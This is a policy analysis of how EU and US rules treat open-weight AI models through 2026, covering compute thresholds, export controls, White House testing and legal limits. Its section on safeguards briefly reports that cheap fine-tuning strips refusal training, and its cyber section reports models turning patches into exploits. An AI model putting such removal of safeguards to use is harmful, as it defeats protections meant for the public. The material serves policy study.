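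Kimi K3's licence probably disqualifies it from the EU exemption under the Commission's guidelines, because some companies that sell access to the model must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Even without the exemption, Moonshot would have to evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities only if the model counted as posing systemic risk.

Even leading closed models can fall below the state threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. An open-weight model that matches one of them a few months later could easily fall below the threshold too.

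A Chinese developer above the threshold might still avoid most of the duties in California and New York, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025. At that pace, Z.ai would not pass $500 million until 2028, although its market value was about $65 billion in July 2026.

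### How a fixed threshold exempts more capable models

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, an ability that takes *C* operations today will take

*C* / *g*^*t*

operations after *t* years. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that first requires 10^26 operations requires only 10^25 about 15 months later.

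If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 65 between August 2024, when the EU AI Act entered into force, and December 2026. A model as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations in 2024 would then need about 1.5 × 10^23, just above the level at which the Commission considers a model general-purpose. If efficiency improved threefold each year instead, the factor would be about 13.

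This is policy decay in Waikar's sense. Nobody votes for it, and no new clause appears in the law for opponents to attack.

Developers also spend more on compute as chips improve, so the number of open models above the threshold may grow at the same time. Kimi K3 may be one of them. A regulator who counts only the covered models could therefore think the rule is becoming stricter, while the models it doesn't cover become more dangerous.

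Distillation adds to the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in a statement published by the company that large-scale distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. When a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one, the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that compute thresholds also miss small models that people run and modify on ordinary hardware.

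### Safeguards that survive modification

An exemption for capable open models would be easier to defend if developers could build in safeguards that users cannot remove. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not achieve this. Gomes cites a 2025 AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can undo such safeguards within minutes. He also notes that researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through its developer's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. But the developer of a closed model can restrict that service afterwards.

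Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small language models. The models withstood far more retraining than models with conventional safeguards, and they did not become noticeably worse at other subjects. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and a determined group could eventually teach them the missing material.

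Moonshot did something similar on a much larger scale in October 2026. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want to publish weights that extended "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". China had proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware a week earlier. Filtering is probably less effective against hacking than against biological weapons, since hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot kept. Still, Moonshot's decision shows that a company can publish a leading open model while deliberately limiting one of its abilities.

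Two other ideas are at an earlier stage. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which aims to confine a dangerous ability to a part of the model that developers can remove before release. Gomes proposes building controls into chips so that they could verify what software they run. These controls would still work if the model were changed in any way, but existing chips lack them, and he acknowledges that the proposal raises questions about civil liberties.

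### Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers

Developers of open-weight models argue that defenders need powerful hacking tools too. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai wants maintainers of open-source software and small security teams to have tools that a few closed-model companies would otherwise control. Moonshot adds that open models help organisations inspect older systems that receive little attention. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

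Price strengthens this argument. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A small charity or a town council may be able to afford only the cheaper model. Criminals also benefit from the low price, and they don't need permission to test a target.

The main argument on the other side is that attackers adapt faster than defenders. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Software makers often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested what an attacker could do in that interval. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each.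 A defender with the same model cannot prevent this unless the software maker also delivers updates faster.

Defenders are better off if they get a new ability first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 was available to anyone less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. That was enough time to find many flaws, but probably not for every hospital and power company to install the fixes. In cybersecurity, delaying the open release of a new ability may be more useful than banning it permanently, because defenders need the ability eventually.

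Openness is harder to justify in biology than in software. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A software maker can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine has to go through trials and production before doctors can use it. Scientists would lose some useful help if developers removed dangerous biological knowledge from open models, but few need that help from a model that anyone can download.

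Amodei opposes a ban on open models and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His company would benefit if the tests slowed its free competitors, but testing would provide evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities, which a compute threshold does not measure. The EU presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations. This presumption excludes an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations even if it is dangerously good at biology, and includes one trained with 2 × 10^25 even if its developer has removed that knowledge.

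## US federal policy on open-weight models, 2024 to December 2026

The US government does not require the safety tests that Amodei proposes. The Biden and Trump administrations both left developers free to publish their models' weights. At first, officials had too little evidence to justify a restriction. Later, they also saw American open models as an advantage over China. In August 2026, according to people familiar with the plan, the White House exempted American open-weight models from voluntary tests meant for the most capable closed models.

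### The 2024 recommendation to monitor open models

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department how the government should treat powerful models with published weights. The department's response, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), drew on 332 public comments and found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

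NTIA therefore advised against restrictions for the time being, but it also stated when the government should reconsider. Officials would choose indicators for each risk in advance, set a threshold for each indicator and plan responses. They would consider intervening once an indicator had crossed its threshold and the marginal risks of publication had come to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. They could, for example, require a licence before release, or ban publication of the weights while still letting the developer offer the model through its own servers.

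An appendix to NTIA's report illustrates the method with someone who uses a model to build a weapon, and its indicators are how much training the person needs and how easily they can get the materials. If a master's degree is enough and suppliers sell the materials without legal restrictions, officials should consider restricting either certain models or the materials. If the person needs a doctorate and the suppliers are heavily regulated, officials don't need to act. NTIA offered these only as examples and left specialists to set the actual thresholds.

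NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when a new capability appears in closed models and when it appears in open ones. It thought restrictions would work only before an open model had the capability, so it wanted the government to test leading closed models as an early warning. By late 2026, the runway was three to seven months.

NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor and respond to many of these risks. Six months later, President Trump rescinded the order that had commissioned the report. NTIA's condition for restricting open models was clear in principle, but nobody could apply it without first setting the thresholds.

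### The 2025 export rule and the AI Action Plan

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first US export controls on model weights. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS would normally have granted licences for exports to listed allies, such as Japan and Germany, and refused them for other destinations.

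Published weights needed no export licence, because US export rules generally don't cover published software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this principle to AI models, though it could have made an exception, as the Commerce Department did for encryption software in 1996. BIS also exempted models built from published ones, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

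The controls on closed models would also have loosened as open models grew, because the rule did not cover a closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced published one. If a company anywhere had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, American companies could have exported closed models trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence. This made some sense, since a government gains little by restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download. But it also meant that a Chinese developer could have relaxed American export controls by publishing a large enough model. ArentFox Schiff describes no condition under which the rule would have controlled published weights.

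None of this took effect in practice. BIS had given companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. According to the law firm Steptoe, the administration claimed that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Neither reason concerned open models. The withdrawal lifted the controls on closed weights, so open models no longer had an advantage under export law.

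The administration set out its view of open models in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan favours them for familiar reasons: startups can use them without depending on one supplier, organisations with sensitive data can run them in-house, and academics need them for rigorous experiments. It also says they have "geostrategic value", because they could become global standards and the United States should want those standards to be American. It leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer".

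The plan's section on open models contains no condition for revisiting this policy. NTIA had wanted to watch for reasons to restrict open models, but its job was now to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. In the plan, the administration also asked CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and several agencies to collect intelligence on foreign AI projects. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared.

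### The June 2026 executive order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

After Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed a jump in hacking ability in April 2026, the White House prepared an executive order on testing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that President Trump was about to sign it in late May and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed it. He signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) notes that the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model before the developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30.

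The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns hacking ability, not biological weapons. It directed agencies to develop a classified test and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to have a model assessed. If it qualified, they could give the government early access and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model before other customers.

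The order doesn't mention open weights. Its test depends on what a model can do, so it could also apply to an open model before release. A developer could share the weights privately with the government and trusted partners for a month and then publish them.

President Trump's order gives the government no new power to stop the publication of AI models. It includes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for their "development, publication, release, or distribution". Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which makes the attacker responsible whether the model is open or closed.

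About two weeks later, the government acted with much less restraint toward a closed model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, writes that in mid-June the government "switched off" Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model. Anthropic later restored it. Masnick's (2026) critical commentary, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, dismisses the government's alarm as groundless.

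The episode supports both sides of the debate about openness. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost access overnight, which cannot happen to a company that has downloaded its model. But if Fable 5 had been dangerous, the government could have contained it only because Anthropic had not released the weights.

### Kimi K3 and the threat to restrict Chinese models

In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3, from Moonshot, gave officials a reason to reconsider their support for open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that it unsettled Silicon Valley by nearly matching the performance of leading US models at a fraction of the cost, although government testers found it clearly weaker at hacking. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, by 20 July news reports said the administration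 was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation the next day. Masnick quotes him as telling Fox Business that if foreign developers were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also regarded Chinese distillation as theft of intellectual property, according to Axios.

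The evidence that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5 was disputed. Masnick doubts that Moonshot had time to do it, because Fable 5 had been available only briefly and was offline for part of that period. He also objects to the word "theft", since American companies trained their own models on other people's work. In June, Anthropic had told a Senate committee that Alibaba, another Chinese company, had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it, but that accusation could not settle whether Moonshot had distilled Fable 5.

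Bessent also wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that American models had no detailed safety standards yet. Researchers worried that any restriction would affect their work, and advocates of open models feared that treating distillation as theft could lead to restrictions on independently developed models.

None of these proposals applied the condition that NTIA had set in 2024. Officials were concerned mainly with who had made the model and how, and much less with whether publishing it increased the risk of an attack. Banning American businesses from using the model would have done little to reduce that risk, because criminals could still have downloaded the weights.

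### The open letter and the replies

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Masnick credits Nvidia with organising the letter, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft.

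Several of the signatories, including Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Mistral, had already opposed SB 1047 or the EU's rules for models. The theory of entrenchment predicts lasting coalitions like this one, which had since grown much larger.

Tom's Hardware observed that none of the original signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* sold access to a closed frontier model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which both offer mostly closed models, joined within days. SpaceX joined at the same time. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and a later version also lists Amazon. Anthropic did not sign.

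The signatories compared open-weight models to the open-source software that runs most of the internet. They argued that open models spread access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admitted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

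The letter doesn't name China or Moonshot, though its timing left little doubt that they had prompted it. The signatories asked, in fairly general terms, for computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They accepted legal action against people who unlawfully extract value from closed models, but not sweeping limits on distillation.

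They welcomed outside evaluation and did not ask the government to exempt open models from testing, but they wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is much weaker than NTIA's, because NTIA wanted officials to act on early signs in closed models.

The table compares the main positions in July.

| | Restricting open models | Safety testing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
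| Signatories of the letter | Oppose prohibition and premature restrictions | Favour outside evaluation; no request for mandatory tests | Use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction |
| Anthropic | Opposes a ban, including on Chinese models | Mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed | Deter it on an industrial scale |
| OpenAI | Chinese progress is no argument against openness | Wants a national framework that evaluates new models quickly | Warns against it |
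| Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | Considers sanctions on foreign developers that steal | Same standards for Chinese and American models | Regards it as theft |

In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei explained why the company had refused to sign. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and that a secret model might be worse, so he wanted tighter controls on advanced chips. His second fear was misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks, and to address it he wanted mandatory tests before release.

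Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but he did not agree that open models necessarily make AI safer or help defenders more than attackers. He wanted tests to answer those questions case by case. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He also admitted that testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese government would have to take part. This is a serious weakness because the best open models are Chinese, and an American testing law could not make Moonshot hand over its weights before publication.

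OpenAI was less specific. It described open source as a way of "democratizing access" within a national framework, but Axios noted that it had not explained how that framework would treat open models. A company could consistently hold this view and sign the letter, since the signatories had not rejected testing.

Axios includes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, among critics who call the scrutiny of open models potential regulatory capture, meaning that established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Constantin reports that after Google and OpenAI had signed, Sacks wrote that the whole tech industry "save for Anthropic" supported open-source AI.

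This charge has some merit. Anthropic has published no open-weight model, and a test that took into account that safeguards can be removed might fail a capable open model while passing an equally capable closed one.

But the charge applies more to a ban than to a test that exempts weaker models. Amodei admitted that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, and he opposed a ban. The signatories also had commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models and Microsoft rents out computers for the same purpose. Everyone in this dispute stood to gain from their own proposal, so it is more useful to ask whether an open model can do something dangerous, which a test can at least partly answer.

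### The August exemption from voluntary testing

The White House finished the framework for the tests by 1 August, as the June order required. An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August the White House presented the framework to leading technology companies but did not publish it, so everything known about how it treats open models comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

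Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that the tests in the White House's AI vetting plan would focus on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-source or open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The article adds that open models did not yet have the advanced capabilities of the top US models.

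The Chinese news agency Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) gives a fuller account based on American media reports. The framework would cover only closed American models that show "state-of-the-art" hacking ability in performance tests. Xinhua cites the *Wall Street Journal* as saying that developers and the White House might disagree about what counts as state of the art, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part. It also reports, citing unnamed people, that open-weight models could later become subject to testing if their capabilities increased sharply.

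It is unclear from these accounts what kind of exemption this is, and only the text could settle the question. The White House may have excluded open models explicitly, regardless of their capabilities. Or it may have set a capability threshold that no American open model had reached, and journalists described this as an exemption. The reported focus on closed models suggests the first interpretation, while the possibility of later testing fits the second better.

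Testing is voluntary, so the exemption does not relieve open developers of any legal duty. According to published accounts, it also does not prevent them from asking for a test. But some industry representatives told journalists that it would be risky for a company to release a covered model without government review, so closed developers may feel obliged to take part, while open developers apparently do not face this pressure.

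The exemption also affects defenders. Under the June order, critical infrastructure operators can receive a closed model before the public does and use it to find flaws in their own systems. Early access to an open model would help them even more, but the framework reportedly includes no delay for American open developers comparable to the two weeks Z.ai planned for GLM-5.3.

The best defence of the exemption is NTIA's idea of using closed models as an early warning. If the government tests every leading closed model, it learns what open models will probably be able to do several months later. It can use that time to fix its own systems and warn others. But NTIA also wanted officials to be able to restrict open models if the warning was serious enough. The June order gives them no such power, and the reported framework doesn't appear to add one. Officials could decide that a model was too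 dangerous to publish and still have no agreed way to stop an American company from publishing it.

Open developers knew little about the terms of their exemption. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had shown the framework to selected companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favoured the largest laboratories.

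Secrecy makes the exemption harder to rely on and therefore easier to withdraw. A startup cannot sensibly build its business on an unpublished policy that may stop applying above an unknown level of capability. The White House could also change the framework without a vote in Congress or a public repeal, and critics would have difficulty proving that it had.

### The September bill and the White House accord

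Congress also started to treat open models as a matter of competition with China. In early September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation that would promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones. This is much milder than a ban, because American companies could still use Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

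The bill's distinction between American and Chinese models makes sense for some risks, such as a Chinese developer training a model to repeat official propaganda or the Chinese government influencing what a model refuses to answer. It is not useful for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because a dangerous American model would be just as dangerous once published. Wider adoption of that model would also make its developer more important to the economy.

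President Trump and AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

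These commitments apply to companies rather than to particular models, so a company is still covered when it publishes a model's weights. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published open-weight models. Their auditors could examine how each company decides whether a model is safe to publish, but the standards will determine whether they must. Amazon, which developed the best American open-weight model, is not among the six companies.

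The accord could therefore partly make up for the August exemption. An audit could show whether a developer had tested an open model after removing its safeguards, though it would not show the government what that model can do.

### Why the White House exempted open models

The White House has not publicly explained the exemption. Officials may have judged that American open models were not yet dangerous, given in to industry pressure, or wanted to help American developers compete with China.

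The judgement about risk would have been reasonable in August, because American open models were well behind the best closed ones and the unnamed sources expected testing to extend to open models if their capabilities jumped. But it doesn't explain why the White House would exclude open models as a category. The June order already limited the tests to models above a capability threshold, so a separate exemption for open models would matter only for those capable enough to be tested. This objection doesn't apply if the White House merely applied the threshold and journalists called the result an exemption.

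The timing is consistent with industry pressure. The signatories published their letter on 24 July, the White House finished the framework about a week later, and the exemption became public on 5 August. Companies had also pressed for a shorter testing period before the June order, and the White House shortened it, though not as much as some wanted. However, the signatories had asked that open models not be restricted, which is different from asking for an exemption from voluntary tests. The White House generally left smaller open-source companies out of its discussions, and the companies expected to face testing had little reason to want their free competitors exempted. Large supporters of open models such as Nvidia and Microsoft may have influenced the result privately, but nothing published shows that they asked for the exemption.

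Competition with China explains more of the record. The administration had described open models as strategically valuable a year before the letter, when few people in Washington were discussing Kimi. In July 2026 it considered penalties for Chinese open models, and in August it reportedly exempted American ones from a test. The bill in Congress made the same distinction. Even a month's delay matters, since in December the best American open model trailed the best Chinese one by about three months.

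The most likely explanation is that competition with China made officials want to favour American open models, and that the models' limited abilities made this seem safe. The letter probably strengthened their view more than it changed it. This conclusion is tentative because the text is secret and the unnamed sources who described it may have had their own motives.

A more capable American open model would provide better evidence of why officials exempted open models. If the six-month lag of Amazon's Ergo is typical, an American open-weight model should match the closed models of August 2026 by about February 2027. If officials exempted open models for being too weak to be dangerous, they should want to test this one before its release. They might still decline if "state of the art" means the level of the best models of the day, as the EU's "high-impact capabilities" does, because that level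 will have risen by then.

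## Legal routes to a narrower exemption as of December 2026

If testers found in early 2027 that a new American open-weight model could help someone make a biological weapon, the European Commission could end the exemption for that model by its own decision. The US president could change federal policy without a vote, but no federal statute clearly lets the government stop a company from publishing weights. Open-weight models trail closed ones by three to seven months, so a procedure that takes longer than that will usually finish after the capability is public.

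### Routes in the European Union

| Route | Who decides | Who can block it | Probable speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designate one model as a systemic risk | Commission | EU courts, if the developer sues | Weeks or months |
| Change the compute threshold or the designation criteria | Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council | Three to six months after the Commission adopts the act |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Commission | EU courts, if the developer sues | Weeks or months |
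| Scheduled review | Commission, which reports to Parliament and Council | Nobody, but a report changes nothing by itself | General report due by 2 August 2028 |
| Amend the Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Any of the three | About eight months for the 2026 amendment |

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training did not exceed 10^25 operations, provided it decides that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The model then loses the open-source exemption. Article 52 lets the Commission do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The developer can request a reassessment only six months or more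 after the decision, and must give new reasons.

None of these criteria specifically concerns weapons, so the Commission would have to build its case on benchmark results. It may also struggle to get evidence before release. Under Article 92, the AI Office can demand access to a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. But the office can use this power to investigate systemic risks only if the model already has systemic-risk status. With any other model, it can check only whether the developer has met its obligations, and only if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. Once the weights are public, the office can test them without permission, but it is too late to prevent the release.

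The Commission can change the threshold or the criteria in Annex XIII through a delegated act, a rule that legislators have empowered it to adopt. It could use one to add a test of a model's biological ability. Under Article 97, it must first consult experts from the member states. The act then takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three.

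Here the exemption's defenders must assemble a majority to stop the change, whereas a change to the existing rule would usually need a majority to pass. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power, but this would not affect acts already in force.

A threshold of 2 × 10^24 operations would cover both DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which each took about 3 × 10^24 to train. It would also cover many harmless models, whose developers would have to argue that their models should not be covered. The Commission could also raise the threshold. Article 51 requires it to consider algorithmic improvements, which favour a lower threshold, and hardware efficiency, which makes large training runs common and may favour a higher one.

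Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request. The clause on withdrawal does not mention systemic risk, so its wording could also cover an exempt model. The Commission has said it will normally start with informal technical dialogue and use its formal powers if that fails.

Developers also have a right to be heard. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* refers to the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which generally gives a company at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. A recall of published weights can do little more than remove the file from the developer's own site and from hosts that cooperate.

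Under Article 112, the Commission must review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. The review of bans matters to open developers because each new ban narrows the exemption for AI systems. The wider report is not due until August 2028.

A full amendment could delete the exemption, but it would take too long to deal with a particular model. The original Act took more than three years to adopt. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) was faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, but they had an unusual reason to hurry, because many of the high-risk rules they wanted to postpone would otherwise have applied from 2 August.

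### State laws and federal preemption

California and New York have no open-source exemption in their AI safety laws to repeal, so legislators would instead have to lower the threshold of 10^26 operations or add a duty to withhold dangerous models. A California bill needs a majority in both chambers and the governor's signature, and it normally takes effect the following January. An urgent bill can take effect immediately but needs two-thirds of each chamber, which SB 1047 would not have reached in the Assembly.

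Courts could weaken even the existing state laws. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and describes California as an early test case. Since the state laws mostly require disclosure, a broad ruling against them would leave open developers with very few duties.

Congress could also preempt the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. Congress had not passed a general preemption law by early December 2026.

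A federal law's effect on open models would depend on whether Congress set a minimum or a maximum standard. States could add duties to a federal minimum. If Congress set a maximum and exempted open models from it, no state could narrow the exemption, and critics would need both chambers of Congress and the president to change it. The wording of even modest federal bills therefore matters. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, that would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for training data. An earlier proposal with the same name raised the possibility of an open-source exemption but did not define it.

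### Executive policy and its legal limits

The president could extend the August testing framework to open models by instructing officials to do so. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had still not published the framework.

But the tests would remain voluntary, and a company could still publish a model that failed one. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory reviews need a ban on models that fail them. That is right if the purpose is to prevent releases, but hospitals and software makers would still get a warning from a voluntary test.

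The president could impose a ban without Congress only if an existing statute allowed it. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The Court recently enforced limits on emergency powers when it struck down the sweeping tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (Del Terzo 2026, *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*). That law would also be an awkward basis for restricting weights because it bars controls on "informational materials", and a litigant has already argued that AI models qualify (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*).

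### What export controls can reach

The executive has already used export law to restrict closed models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June, Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5.

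The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and another over exports that might help foreign military intelligence services. Both Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review essay describe the legal theory as novel. Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model never receives its weights, and Commerce had long treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

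Commerce would not have this difficulty with open weights, since anyone who downloads them receives the technology. But the export rules do not cover published software and technology. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Commerce has a plausible case for requiring a developer to get a licence before sending unreleased weights abroad, because weights on a company's private servers are unpublished. The developer could answer that posting the weights for everyone is publication, which needs no licence. Commerce could strengthen its position by excluding weights from the exemption for published material, as it did for encryption software in 1996. It could do this quickly, because Congress has excused export rules from the usual public comment period. Mayer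 Brown suggests that Commerce could also specify which models it considers dangerous in a temporary control category, 0Y521.

An export licence is almost useless after a model's weights are released. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives this as the reason open-weight models had so far avoided export licensing. The government can still control chips, which Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes as scarce and physically traceable. Chip controls may delay a foreign developer's next model, but they do not stop someone who already has the weights and a suitable computer from running the model.

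The US responded similarly to Kimi K3. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says the government used its trade and sanctions tools against fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, not against open weights themselves. The January 2025 export rule would have extended the licence requirement to closed weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Commerce Department could write a similar clause for open weights, but it could hardly enforce one against a company in Beijing that had already published its model.

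### Whether model weights are speech

A US licence requirement for publishing weights would also revive the First Amendment question from the encryption cases. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a ban on sharing dangerous weights would target what the weights do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code.

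Another Lawfare essay argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is no broader than necessary. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also relies on the public's right to receive information.

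Rozenshtein's distinction seems sound, since people don't read model weights to learn the developer's views. But people use models to write and find information, so a court could protect the weights for their users' sake even if the developer expressed nothing by publishing them.

Vagle argues that lawmakers should build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights, whichever side is right. The main procedural protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. They include short deadlines and prompt judicial review, both of which the encryption rules lacked, and require the government to justify any refusal of a license. Officials also need clear criteria for deciding applications.

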